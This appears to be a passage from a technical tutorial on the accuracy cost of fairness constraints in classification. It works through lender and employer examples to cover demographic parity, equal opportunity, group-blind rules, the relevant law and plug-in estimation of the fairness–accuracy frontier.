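The lender's population shows how the two parts work. Suppose the credit record is the only feature. Two thirds of the people with good records are in group 1, and so are 36% of those with poor records, so the best guess is group 1 for a good record and group 0 for a poor one. The lender's decisions match this guess for every applicant, so the disalignment is zero. The guess is wrong for 35% of people, and this error is the only reason the disparity is 0.30 and not 1. If group membership is also a feature, the lowest possible group error drops to zero. The lender's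 decisions still differ from the group for 35% of people, so disalignment now accounts for the whole gap between 0.30 and 1. The two parts have the same total in both cases because the lender's rule hasn't changed.

An analyst who knows η can compute the disparity of f₀ directly, without the proposition. Limiting disparity to that level doesn't reduce accuracy. The proposition helps explain why the level is high or low. Stricter limits may also leave accuracy unchanged if some people have η exactly equal to 1/2.

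### Why some frontiers are straight and others curved

Menon and Williamson illustrate both propositions with people spread evenly along a line from x = −1 to x = 1. Those to the right of a boundary t are in group 1, and the rest are in group 0. In one version, the label is positive exactly when x is above zero. In the other, the probability of a positive label follows the logistic curve, η = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0.27 at x = −1 to 0.73 at x = 1.

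In both versions, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with x above zero. For t between 0 and 1, it accepts all of group 1 and a fraction t/(1 + t) of group 0, so its disparity is 1/(1 + t). When t is zero, the label boundary and the group boundary coincide and the disparity is 1. As t grows, more people lie between the two boundaries, where the label is probably positive but the group is 0. The disparity therefore falls, and the rule meets a wider range of disparity limits with no loss of accuracy.

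Below the lowest disparity that can be reached without losing accuracy, the shape of the frontier depends on η. When labels are certain, |2η − 1| is 1 for everybody, so every changed decision is a mistake. Refusing people in group 1, the smaller group when t is above zero, reduces disparity with the least loss of accuracy. Each unit of disparity removed this way lowers accuracy by that group's share, (1 − t)/2. This rate is constant, so the frontier is a straight line.

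With logistic labels, |2η − 1| is approximately |x|/2 for people near zero. Accepting somebody in group 0 just below zero adds almost no error. The next person is slightly further from zero and adds slightly more, so the price rises steadily from zero and the frontier is curved. Menon and Williamson measure fairness by group error. Measured by the disparity in acceptance rates, their populations have these costs:

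| Group boundary t | Free disparity | Cost of parity, certain labels | Cost of parity, logistic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 points | 6.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 16.7 points | 4.6 points |

At t = 0, halving the disparity lowers accuracy by 25 points with certain labels, which is half the loss from reaching parity. With logistic labels it lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points, a quarter of the loss from reaching parity. The loss is smaller in the logistic population partly because its labels are so hard to predict that even the most accurate rule is wrong for 38% of people.

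The same reasoning gives an approximation for any population in which η varies continuously. Let d₁ be the density of η just above 1/2 in the favoured group, and d₀ the density just below 1/2 in the other group. A density of 4 means that about 4% of the group lies within 0.01 of the threshold on that side. A multiplier λ moves each group's threshold by λ/(2p_a), which changes the group's acceptance rate by about d_a × λ/(2p_a). Adding the two changes gives the disparity removed, D, and the area under the graph of λ against disparity gives

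cost ≈ D²/(d₁/p₁ + d₀/p₀)

In the logistic population with t = 0, both densities are 4 and both shares are 1/2, so removing a disparity of 1 should reduce accuracy by about 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. The exact reduction is 6.2 points.

The accuracy cost roughly quadruples when the disparity to remove doubles, and it halves when the number of people near the threshold doubles. The approximation fails when the thresholds move past the region where the densities are roughly constant. It also fails in populations like the employer's, where nobody is near 1/2.

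### Similar groups, equal base rates and free parity

If η has the same distribution in both groups, f₀ accepts the same share of each group, so demographic parity doesn't reduce accuracy. The other three criteria don't reduce it either, because a group's true-positive and false-positive rates under f₀ depend only on its distribution of η. For example, the true-positive rate is the average of η over the group with refused people counted as zero, divided by the average of η over the whole group.

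If η has the same distribution in both groups, parity requires no loss of accuracy, but this can also be true when the distributions differ. Suppose half of group 1 has η = 0.9 and half has 0.1, while half of group 0 has 0.7 and half has 0.2. The base rates are 50% and 45%, but f₀ accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. It doesn't satisfy equal opportunity, because the true-positive rates are 90% and 78%.

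*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which everybody in one group has η = 1 and everybody in the other has η = 1/2, where accepting and rejecting are equally accurate. Although the two distributions do not overlap, accepting everybody satisfies parity and has the lowest possible error, which is 25% if the groups are equally large.

Their other example has a positive accuracy cost although both groups have a base rate of one third. In one group, the features identify exactly who is positive. In the other, everybody has η = 1/3. The most accurate rule therefore accepts a third of the first group and nobody in the second. If the groups are equally large, accepting a random third of the second group achieves parity with the fewest extra mistakes. Each of these acceptances adds 1/3 of a mistake on average, and the people accepted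 are a sixth of the population, so the accuracy cost is 1/18, or 5.6 points. The cost exists because the features help predict the outcome in only one of the groups.

A large disparity can also be removed with little loss of accuracy. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and everybody in group 1 has η = 0.51 while everybody in group 0 has η = 0.49. The most accurate rule accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0. Reversing every decision in one group removes the whole disparity and adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the error, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. To predict the loss of accuracy, an analyst needs to know how close the affected people are to the threshold, not only the gaps in base rates and acceptance rates.

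The acceptance gap does give an upper limit. Each changed decision adds at most one mistake, and changing decisions in the smaller group removes the most disparity per decision. If D is the disparity of f₀, a group-aware rule can therefore meet any limit δ below D at a cost of at most

min(p₀, p₁) × (D − δ)

For the employer under exact parity, this ceiling is 0.4 × 0.50, or 20 points, far above the actual cost of 4.4 points. The cost reaches the ceiling only if every changed decision is certain to be a mistake.

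### Perfectly predictable labels

If the employer had a test that showed exactly who would do the job well, the most accurate rule would make no mistakes. It would therefore satisfy equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalised odds without losing any accuracy.

Demographic parity would still have a cost, because 60% of group 1 and 38% of group 0 are qualified. If the employer accepts a share q of a group whose base rate is b, it must make a mistake about at least a share |b − q| of that group. The lowest error under parity is therefore the smallest value of

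p₁|b₁ − q| + p₀|b₀ − q|

Moving q by one percentage point away from a group's base rate adds six mistakes in group 1 and four in group 0. The employer should therefore leave group 1 at 60% and make all the mistakes in group 0, where it accepts 88 unqualified people. In general,

cost of parity = min(p₀, p₁) × |b₁ − b₀|

For the employer, the cost is 0.4 × 0.22, or 8.8 points. With a disparity limit δ, the gap to close shrinks to |b₁ − b₀| − δ, so the frontier is a straight line, as in the example with certain labels. Xian and colleagues prove a general version for any number of groups and classes. For yes-or-no decisions, the best common acceptance rate is the median of the base rates, weighted by group size. If three groups make up 45%, 30% and 25% of the population and have base rates of 60%, 40% and 30%, the best common rate is 40% and the cost is 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 11.5 points.

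The perfect test doubles the employer's accuracy cost of parity, from 4.4 points to 8.8, even though the employer changes only 88 decisions instead of 220, because it knows those 88 to be right and was unsure about the 220. The overall error under parity still falls from 26.4% to 8.8%. An institution that compares two models only by their accuracy cost of fairness could therefore prefer the one that makes three times as many mistakes.

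The perfect-label formula is easy to compute because it needs only the group shares and base rates, but the actual cost can be higher than the formula's result when labels are uncertain. In the example with equal base rates and unequal information, the formula gives zero, but the actual cost is 5.6 points.

### A lower bound from base rates

A related result covers every rule and every population, whether or not anybody can predict the labels. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact demographic parity the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap in base rates:

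e₁ + e₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

The proof needs two steps. In any group, the acceptance rate minus the base rate equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives, because correct decisions cancel out. The absolute difference between the acceptance rate and the base rate is therefore at most the group's error rate. Under parity both groups have the same acceptance rate q, so

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |b₁ − q| + |q − b₀| ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

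If a classifier accepts two groups at the same rate, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the gap between their base rates, b₀ and b₁. If the acceptance rates differ by δ, the two groups' error rates sum to at least |b₁ − b₀| − δ. These bounds hold for any features and any training method, including for classifiers that don't use group membership.

Zhao and Gordon show that the bound is tight with an example population in which the label coincides with the group. The employer with a perfect test also reaches the bound under parity. It misclassifies about 22% of group 0 and no one in group 1, and these error rates add up to the gap in base rates. With the employer's real information, the two groups' error rates add up to 54% under parity, far above the bound, but they already add up to 44% under the most accurate rule.

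This result is a lower bound on total error, not on the accuracy lost to fairness. Multiplying the sum by the smaller group's share shows that any rule with equal acceptance rates has an overall error of at least min(p₀, p₁) × |b₁ − b₀|, which is 8.8% for the employer. The employer's error is already 22% without any fairness requirement, so the bound doesn't help estimate how much accuracy the employer would lose by equalizing acceptance rates. The bound is useful when a model's error is already close to zero, or for checking a claim that a system can be highly accurate and have equal acceptance rates despite very different base rates.

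The bound gives each group's error rate equal weight regardless of group size, so the overall error can be low even when the error rate for a minority is high. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, the base rates differ by 30 percentage points and the labels are perfectly predictable, the lowest overall error under parity is 1.5%. The rule that achieves this makes no errors on the majority and misclassifies 30% of the minority.

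Zhao and Gordon tested their result on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network alone and then against an *adversary*, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features. A weight sets how strongly training penalises features that make the adversary more accurate.

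| Training | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 0.189 |
| Adversary, weight 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 0.113 |
| Adversary, weight 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 0.032 |
| Adversary, weight 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 0.028 |

The sum of the errors rises as the disparity falls, as Zhao and Gordon expected. But at weight 5 the bound is only 16.5%, while the observed sum is 29.5%, so the experiment is consistent with the theorem but isn't a close test of it.

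The step from weight 5 to weight 50 also shows why a measured loss can exceed the inherent cost. It lowers the disparity by 0.004 and raises the error by 3.5 points. Changing the weight-5 model's predictions for 0.4% of the women would have lowered the disparity just as much. Women make up 33% of the data, so this would have added at most 0.13 points of error. Nearly all of the 3.5 points therefore comes from the training method, not the fairness requirement.

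### The cost as a transport problem

Xian and colleagues give an exact formula for the lowest error under demographic parity when the rule can use group membership. They represent each decision as moving a person along a line from 0 to 1, starting at η. Accepting the person moves them to 1, a distance of 1 − η, and refusing moves them to 0, a distance of η. In both cases the distance is the probability that the decision is wrong, so a rule's error rate is the average distance it moves people.

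Without a fairness requirement, everybody moves to the nearer end. Demographic parity requires the same share q of each group to end up at 1. The shortest total movement that turns one distribution into another, per person, is the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between them. Writing r_a for the distribution of η in group a, and W(r_a, q) for the distance from r_a to a distribution with a share q at 1 and the rest at 0, the theorem is

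lowest error under parity = the minimum over q of p₁W(r₁, q) + p₀W(r₀, q)

A *Wasserstein barycentre* is a distribution that minimises the weighted distance to several others, which makes it a kind of average of them. Here, the barycentre can have people only at the two ends of the line.

For the employer, the best q is 0.6, and the movements are:

| Group | η | Moved to 1 | Moved to 0 | Total distance |
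|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 240 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 120 | 60 | 84 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 180 | 36 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 160 | 0 | 96 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 160 | 16 |

The total is 264 errors for 1,000 people, the same 26.4% error and the same decisions that the multiplier produced. If the institution allows a disparity of δ, each group has its own q, and the two values may differ by at most δ.

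The formula depends only on the group shares and the distribution of η in each group, so an analyst can calculate the cost of parity without knowing which features produced η. Two employers with different application forms have the same cost if their group shares and their histograms of η in each group are the same.

The formula also yields a ceiling on the cost. Let W be the Wasserstein-1 distance between r₁ and r₀. Suppose the larger group keeps its most accurate rule and the smaller group adopts the same acceptance rate. By the triangle inequality, the smaller group's error is then at most W above the larger group's error. Its error under its own most accurate rule was at most W below the larger group's error. The change therefore raises the smaller group's error by at most 2W, and

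cost of parity ≤ 2 × min(p₀, p₁) × W

For the employer, W is 0.22 and the ceiling is 17.6 points. A large accuracy cost thus requires a large distance between the groups' distributions, as Xian and colleagues suggest. But the cost can be small even when the distance is large, because movement that doesn't cross 1/2 changes no decisions.

In *regression*, by contrast, the institution must publish a score instead of a decision, and parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups. When scores are judged by mean squared error, the most accurate score is always unique, so parity increases the error whenever the distributions of that score differ between the groups. In the earlier example, with η of 0.9 and 0.1 in one group and 0.7 and 0.2 in the other, an employer that only makes decisions can satisfy parity without losing accuracy. An employer that publishes scores would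 have to change them, for instance to 0.8 and 0.15 in both groups, which would raise its mean squared error by 0.00625 if the groups were equally large.

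## The cost when group membership cannot be used

A rule with one threshold per group has the lowest possible error at any disparity limit, but the decision-maker must know each applicant's group and be allowed to use it. Applicants may not disclose their group, the institution may never have asked, or it may have the data but be forbidden to use it when deciding. Hou and Zhang call a rule *group-blind* if its designer can learn from past records that include the group, but the rule uses only the features x of a new applicant.

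### What the law allows

In the United States, treating people differently because of their race or sex is *disparate treatment*, and setting a separate threshold for each race is a clear example. A neutral rule that selects one group less often can also be unlawful because of its *disparate impact*, the doctrine behind the four-fifths rule. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard that race-conscious university admissions were unlawful. Federal agencies have since cut back disparate-impact rules too. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds recipients of federal money, but intentional discrimination remains unlawful under Title VI. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit discrimination rule, according to the CFPB's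 *12 CFR Part 1002*, and barred lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs. The Education Department made a similar change in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). At least two lawsuits challenge the credit rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Agencies cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision in Title VII, the employment statute, because Congress wrote it into the law in 1991.

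European Union law forbids both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies both ideas to race and ethnic origin, and other directives apply them to sex, age, religion, disability and sexual orientation at work. The directives allow some positive action, but the Court of Justice has read this allowance narrowly. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider that relies on this exception is usually in the group-blind setting, because it may use data on group membership while building the rule but has no general permission to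 use it in individual decisions.

### Guessing the group

When the rule cannot see the group, the class probability is an average over the two groups. With g(x) for the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1,

η(x) = g(x) × η₁(x) + (1 − g(x)) × η₀(x)

With this η(x), the general form of the rule under demographic parity accepts a person when

η(x) > 1/2 + λ(g(x) − p₁)/(2p₁p₀)

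Hou and Zhang interpret the correction to the threshold as a guess about the person's group, made with some degree of confidence. The sign of g(x) − p₁ gives the guess. If it is positive, the person's features are more common in group 1 than in group 0, and the rule treats the person as a probable member of group 1. The size of the difference gives the confidence, and the threshold moves in proportion to it. If the features carry no information about the group, g(x) equals p₁ and the threshold stays at 1/2 however large the penalty.

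They work this out for equal opportunity, where the guess concerns only people with a positive label. The probability that such a person belongs to group 1 replaces g(x), and group 1's share of those people replaces p₁.

### The employer without group membership

Suppose the employer from the worked example no longer sees the group and cannot tell apart the two groups' middle bands or their bottom bands. It sees three score bands:

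| Band | People | η | Share in group 1 | Weight in the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 320 | 0.9 | 75% | 0.625 |
| Middle | 340 | 0.506 | 53% | −0.294 |
| Bottom | 340 | 0.153 | 53% | −0.294 |

The weight is (g − p₁)/(p₁p₀), with p₁ = 0.6. The middle band is 53% group 1, but its weight is negative, like group 0's, because 53% is below group 1's 60% share of all applicants. When the group was known, the weights were 1.67 for group 1 and −2.5 for group 0, so each decision now changes the disparity much less.

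Without a fairness requirement, the group-blind employer accepts the top and middle bands. This rule accepts 70% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, a disparity of 0.10, and has an error of 25.2%. The group-aware employer's most accurate rule had a disparity of 0.50 and an error of 22.0%. Being unable to use group membership therefore raises the error by 3.2 percentage points and removes most of the disparity. The blind rule makes exactly the same decisions as the best group-aware rule with a disparity of 0.10.

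Below that level, the two employers' choices differ. The blind employer can't accept more people from group 0's middle band, since it already accepts all of them, and it can't refuse people from group 1's middle band without refusing group 0's as well. Its best remaining option is to refuse people in the top band at random. Of every four people it refuses there, three belong to group 1 and one to group 0. Group 1's acceptance rate falls by 3/600, or 0.5 percentage points, and group 0's by 1/400, or 0.25 points, so four refusals narrow the gap by 0.25 points. Each refusal adds 0.8 expected mistakes, so four add 0.0032 to the error rate. The error rate therefore rises by 0.0032/0.0025 = 1.28 per unit of disparity removed. Accepting people from the bottom band instead would raise it by 2.36 per unit.

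| Disparity limit | Error, group known | Error, group unknown |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.20 | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| 0.10 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.05 | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| 0 | 26.4% | 38.0% |

To reach exact parity, the employer refuses a random half of the top band, which gives both groups an acceptance rate of 50%. At λ = 1.28, the threshold is 0.90 in the top band and 0.31 in the other two. The employer therefore accepts everybody with a 50.6% chance of doing the job well. People in the top band have a 90% chance, exactly at their threshold, so accepting and refusing them are equally good under the penalty and the employer can choose among them at random. Without randomizing, the employer can reach parity only by making the same decision for everyone, and accepting all 1,000 applicants gives an error of 48.8%.

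Parity lowers the blind employer's accuracy by 12.8 points from its own starting point, compared with 4.4 points for the group-aware employer. Group 0 is also worse off than with no fairness requirement. Its acceptance rate falls from 60% to 50% because the employer refuses 40 of the group's 80 strongest applicants and accepts nobody new. Under demographic parity, a group-aware rule cannot lower the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate, because it never raises that group's threshold.

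Equal opportunity adds much less error than demographic parity here. The blind employer's most accurate rule accepts 90% of the good applicants in group 1 and 89.5% of those in group 0. To close the gap, the employer refuses one person in 24 from the top band, which raises the error by 1.1 points, to 26.3%. The multiplier is higher than under demographic parity, at 2.03 points of error per point of disparity, but the total increase is small because there is only half a point of disparity to remove.

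### Why the price can grow without limit

Changing a blind decision about a person costs

|2η − 1| × p₁p₀/|g − p₁|

in error per unit of disparity. The denominator is small when the features say little about the group. In the group-aware case it can't be small, because g is 0 or 1, and for that reason the group-aware multiplier stays below a fixed limit. For blind rules, Hou and Zhang prove that their general bound of 1/δ cannot be improved by more than a constant factor: for every disparity limit δ, some populations need a multiplier of that order.

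A small family of populations shows how this happens. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and half of all applicants have a good record and half a poor one. In both groups, η = 0.9 for applicants with a good record and η = 0.1 for those with a poor one. Good records are slightly more common in group 1, where a share 1/2 + δ of applicants has one, than in group 0, where the share is 1/2 − δ. The most accurate rule accepts everyone with a good record and rejects everyone else, which gives an error of 10% and a disparity of 2δ. Now suppose the institution must reduce the disparity to δ.

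A blind institution has to refuse half of the people with good records at random, or accept half of those with poor ones. Either change adds 20 points of error, whatever δ is. A group-aware institution instead refuses a few people with good records in group 1.

| Rates with no requirement | Limit δ | Blind multiplier | Cost, blind | Cost, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.05 | 4 | 20 points | 2 points |
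| 51% and 49% | 0.01 | 20 | 20 points | 0.4 points |
| 50.1% and 49.9% | 0.001 | 200 | 20 points | 0.04 points |

The accuracy lost by a group-aware rule is at most the smaller group's share times the disparity removed, but blind rules therefore have no such limit. In the second row, limiting the disparity to two percentage points does not reduce accuracy, while limiting it to one reduces accuracy by 20 points. Exact parity would reduce it further, because with a single yes-or-no feature the blind rule can equalise the acceptance rates only by ignoring the record, which gives an error of 50%.

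These populations are extreme, and the theorem does not show that they are common. Hou and Zhang explain that the multiplier becomes large when the features carry little information about the group and the unconstrained rule still exceeds the disparity limit. An institution in that position already has a small disparity. If it can choose its limit, it should compute the accuracy loss at limits just above and just below its current disparity, because the frontier may turn steeply upward there.

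An institution that tries to be fair by deleting features that reveal group membership can reduce the disparity of its most accurate rule, but under the formula, removing the remaining disparity can then require a much larger loss of accuracy. Suppose the blind employer also sees whether an applicant belongs to a certain sports club, which includes 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Within each group and band, members are neither better nor worse at the job, so membership is useful only as a clue to the group. With this feature, the employer's most accurate rule has an error of 23.4% and a disparity of 0.36, up from 0.10 without it. But exact parity now requires an error of only 26.6%, compared with 38.0% for an employer that sees only the bands and 26.4% for one that sees the group.

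### What happens to the order of applicants

A group-aware rule for demographic parity applies the same threshold to everyone in a group, so it never rejects a stronger member of a group while accepting a weaker one. The employer who cannot use group membership routinely makes such decisions.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied the same problem for regression. The institution publishes a score, judged by its mean squared error, and parity requires the same distribution of scores in both groups. If the score can depend on the group, the best score has an explicit formula and keeps the order of the people in each group. If it cannot, they prove that the best score in general does not keep that order, and they know of no explicit formula for it. The best blind score depends on two numbers for each person,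 η(x) and a multiple of the weight that the blind classifier uses, so it also relies on an estimate of the group.

The employer's decisions can be turned into a score by varying the cost c of a false positive and finding the best blind rule with exact parity at each value. The rule accepts everybody if c is below 0.392, the middle band and half of the top band if c is between 0.392 and 0.632, and nobody if c is above 0.632. Each person's score is the highest c at which the rule would accept them, which is 0.632 for the middle band and 0.392 for the bottom band. Each member of the top band gets one of these two scores by a coin toss. Half of each group then has each score. The top band contains the strongest applicants, but its average score is 0.512, well below the middle band's.

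This construction works because the employer's rules are *nested*, meaning that raising c never causes the rule to accept somebody it refused at a lower c. Divol and Gaucher show that if the best fair classifiers are nested, applying a cutoff to the best fair score gives the best fair classifier at every cost, and that if they are not, then at some cost every such cutoff makes more mistakes than necessary. Nestedness can fail because the multiplier changes with c. When c rises, the standard threshold rises too, but the correction for a person who looks like a member of group 0 may grow faster and lower that person's threshold.

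The match always holds when group membership is available, so a bank could compute one fair score and let each branch choose a cutoff to suit its own costs. A bank with a blind score can't rely on this and may need a separate rule for each cost.

### The case for using the group openly

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that an institution that wants equal outcomes should use group membership openly. They criticise *disparate learning processes*, training methods that use group membership to produce a rule that does not take it as an input. The designers of these methods hoped to reduce disparate impact and, by leaving group membership out of the finished rule, to avoid disparate treatment.

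Part of the argument is that a rule blind to group membership may still practise disparate treatment. If the other features reveal the group exactly, a flexible enough blind rule can make the same decisions as a rule with separate thresholds for each group. Hiding the group then only makes it harder for an outsider to see what the rule does.

If the features reveal the group only in part, the rule raises or lowers people's chances because of traits that have nothing to do with the decision. In one example, an employer hires on work experience, women have less experience on average, and hair length is irrelevant to the job. A blind method that aims for parity gives credit for long hair, which helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women. The same happens in the sports club example. To reach parity at an error of 26.6%, the employer accepts everybody in the middle band who is not a member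 and only 37.5% of those who are. Twenty club members from group 0 lose the place they would have had without the fairness requirement, and 36 people from group 1 gain one because they are not members.

Every blind rule is also a group-aware rule that ignores the group, so at any given disparity the best group-aware rule's error is no higher than the best blind rule's. Lipton and colleagues add that group thresholds preserve the ranking of people within each group and harm no one in the disadvantaged group. They also argue that policymakers can discuss a pair of thresholds more easily than a training method's tuning parameter. They acknowledge that their optimality results assume full knowledge of the population.

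Later theory has mostly supported Lipton and colleagues, who had conjectured from simulations that blind rules work by estimating group membership. Divol and Gaucher credit Gaucher and colleagues (2023) with proving this for classification. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, extends the criticism to incentives. In its example of graduate admissions in computer science, a blind method reaches parity by favouring applicants to subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning. This puts a woman who wants to study machine learning at a disadvantage because few women have done so before her. The paper warns that such a method could strengthen the injustice it was meant to reduce.

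The strongest reply to this criticism is that an institution may be unable to see the group or forbidden to use it. Divol and Gaucher accept the criticism but regard the blind problem as crucial for this reason. Such an institution can't use the better group-aware rule, so it has to choose between a blind rule with a fairness penalty and one without. The penalised rule may be the better of the two. When the employer can see sports club membership, it can reduce the disparity from 0.36 to 0.10 by accepting the non-members in the middle band. Accuracy falls by 1.8 points, and nobody loses a place.

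A defender of blind rules can also dispute the word "treatment". A blind rule gives any two people with the same features the same chance of a positive classification, whatever their group, and separate thresholds do not. Someone who thinks race should never change the answer a person gets has a reason to prefer the blind rule even if it makes more errors. This objection is weaker when the designer weighted a feature for its effect on group rates, as with club membership, because the feature then stands in for the group.

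US law has not settled which description counts. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, a law firm's note on the Title VI change, describes the change as in tension with the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. A recipient that follows the guidance would have to examine the features that a blind rule uses to guess the group. Removing them could sharply increase the accuracy lost to achieve parity, as removing club membership does for the employer.

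## Estimating the frontier from data

Every cost so far was calculated from class probabilities that were known exactly. A lender or employer has only records of past applicants and must use them to estimate the class probabilities, the multiplier and the error. The usual method is a *plug-in rule*, which puts estimated class probabilities into the formula for the optimal rule.

### The plug-in procedure

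The analyst splits the records at random into a fitting sample, a tuning sample and a test sample, and then works in four steps:

1. On the fitting sample, train a model to predict the label from the features and the group, with no fairness requirement, and calibrate its scores.
2. On the tuning sample, find the multiplier λ that meets the chosen disparity limit.
3. On the test sample, measure the error and the disparity of the resulting rule.
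4. Repeat the search and the measurement for many limits, and give each point an interval.

A model is *calibrated* if, among people with a score of 0.7, 70% have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. The thresholds apply to probabilities, so a score that only ranks people correctly isn't enough. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) point out in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* that the true class probabilities minimise both squared error and log loss, so training with either loss pushes the scores towards calibration. Large neural networks still tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1. To check calibration, the analyst can hold back part of the fitting sample, divide its members into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share of positive labels. If the two differ, the analyst can correct the scores with an increasing function that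 maps them to the observed shares. Each group needs its own check, because scores that are right on average can be too high in one group and too low in the other.

The search for λ uses bisection, which works because the disparity never rises as λ increases. Take the two equal groups whose disparity was 0.25 − 2.5λ, and a limit of 0.05. The search starts with the range from 0 to 0.5, the smaller group's share. At the midpoint, 0.25, the disparity is −0.375, so λ is too large and the search keeps the lower half. At 0.125 the disparity is −0.06, and it keeps the lower half again. At 0.0625 the disparity is 0.094, which is above the limit, so it keeps the upper half. After six halvings the range is 0.078 to 0.086, which contains the exact answer, 0.08. (The pseudocode in the 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues has two slips. The midpoint is half the sum of the two ends, not half their difference,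 and the search should move up, not down, when the disparity exceeds the limit.)

The test sample is necessary because the search makes the disparity on the tuning sample equal the limit, whatever the disparity is in the population. The analyst measures error on the test sample by counting mistakes against the labels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated.

One trained model gives every point of the frontier under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. This is because a person's class probability doesn't depend on the limit, the fairness criterion or the costs of the two kinds of mistake, and λ affects only the thresholds. A rule that cannot use group membership needs two models, one for the label and one for the group, but these also give the whole frontier without retraining. Menon and Williamson took this approach on the German credit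 data, fitting two logistic regressions and combining their outputs in the formula for the optimal rule.

The cost of fairness is the difference between two rules' error rates on the same people, so it can be estimated more precisely than either error rate alone. Suppose the test sample has 10,000 people and the fair rule changes 800 decisions, 500 from right to wrong and 300 from wrong to right. The cost is two percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28 points. If the analyst had measured the two error rates, of about 25% and 27%, on separate samples of 10,000, the standard error would be 0.62 points. These standard errors cover only the randomness of the test sample. To include the randomness of fitting and tuning, the analyst can repeat the whole procedure on resampled records.

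The plug-in rule uses the features only through the model's score, even with unlimited data. If the scores are calibrated, the rule traces the best trade-off achievable using only the score and the group. The resulting curve lies on or above the true frontier, and a better model can bring it closer.

### Tests on simulated and real data

Zeng and colleagues called this procedure FairBayes in 2022. Their 2024 paper supersedes most of that work and repeats its simulation on a new population. In both simulations, 70% of people are in group 1, the base rates are 70% and 40%, and the features of each combination of group and label form a normally distributed cluster around a randomly drawn centre. The true class probabilities have a formula, so the authors could compute the true frontier and compare the estimate with it. In the 2024 version, Zeng and colleagues used 10,000 people for training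 and 5,000 for testing, and obtained these accuracies:

| Limit | Parity, optimal | Parity, plug-in | Equal opportunity, optimal | Equal opportunity, plug-in | Predictive equality, optimal | Predictive equality, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.745 | 0.744 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.755 |
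| 0.3 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.757 |

The earlier simulation used 20,000 training records, ten features and 100 runs. Under demographic parity, the optimal accuracies at the same limits were 0.735, 0.755, 0.772 and 0.782, and the estimates were within 0.002 of them.

The simulation is a favourable test because its clusters are normally distributed with equal spread. This makes the log-odds of a positive label linear in the features within each group, so a logistic regression has exactly the right form and few coefficients to estimate. The results show that the thresholds work when the class probabilities are nearly right, but not how well a model estimates those probabilities on messier data.

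The disparities varied from run to run by about 0.017 under demographic parity. Most of this variation comes from the test sample. With 3,500 people from one group and 1,500 from the other, the measured difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 0.015. Even a rule with no disparity in the population would have an average absolute disparity of about 0.012 in samples of this size, and the plug-in rule with a limit of zero had 0.013.

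Because a true frontier is convex, an analyst can also catch mistakes by checking its shape. The 2022 paper lists the optimal accuracies under equal opportunity as 0.781, 0.781, 0.787 and 0.787 at limits of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. These can't all be right, because if relaxing the limit from 0 to 0.04 gains nothing, relaxing it further can't gain anything either. The estimates at those limits, 0.779, 0.783, 0.785 and 0.786, have the right shape.

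Nobody knows the true frontier on real data, but an analyst can check whether the rule meets its disparity limit on new people. Zeng and colleagues trained a small neural network on three datasets, splitting each into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this 50 times. On Adult, limits of 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 gave average disparities of 0.006, 0.040, 0.082, 0.122 and 0.158. On COMPAS, a dataset of a few thousand criminal defendants, a limit of zero gave an average disparity of 0.030, and at a limit of 0.12 individual runs varied by about 0.037 around an average of 0.116.

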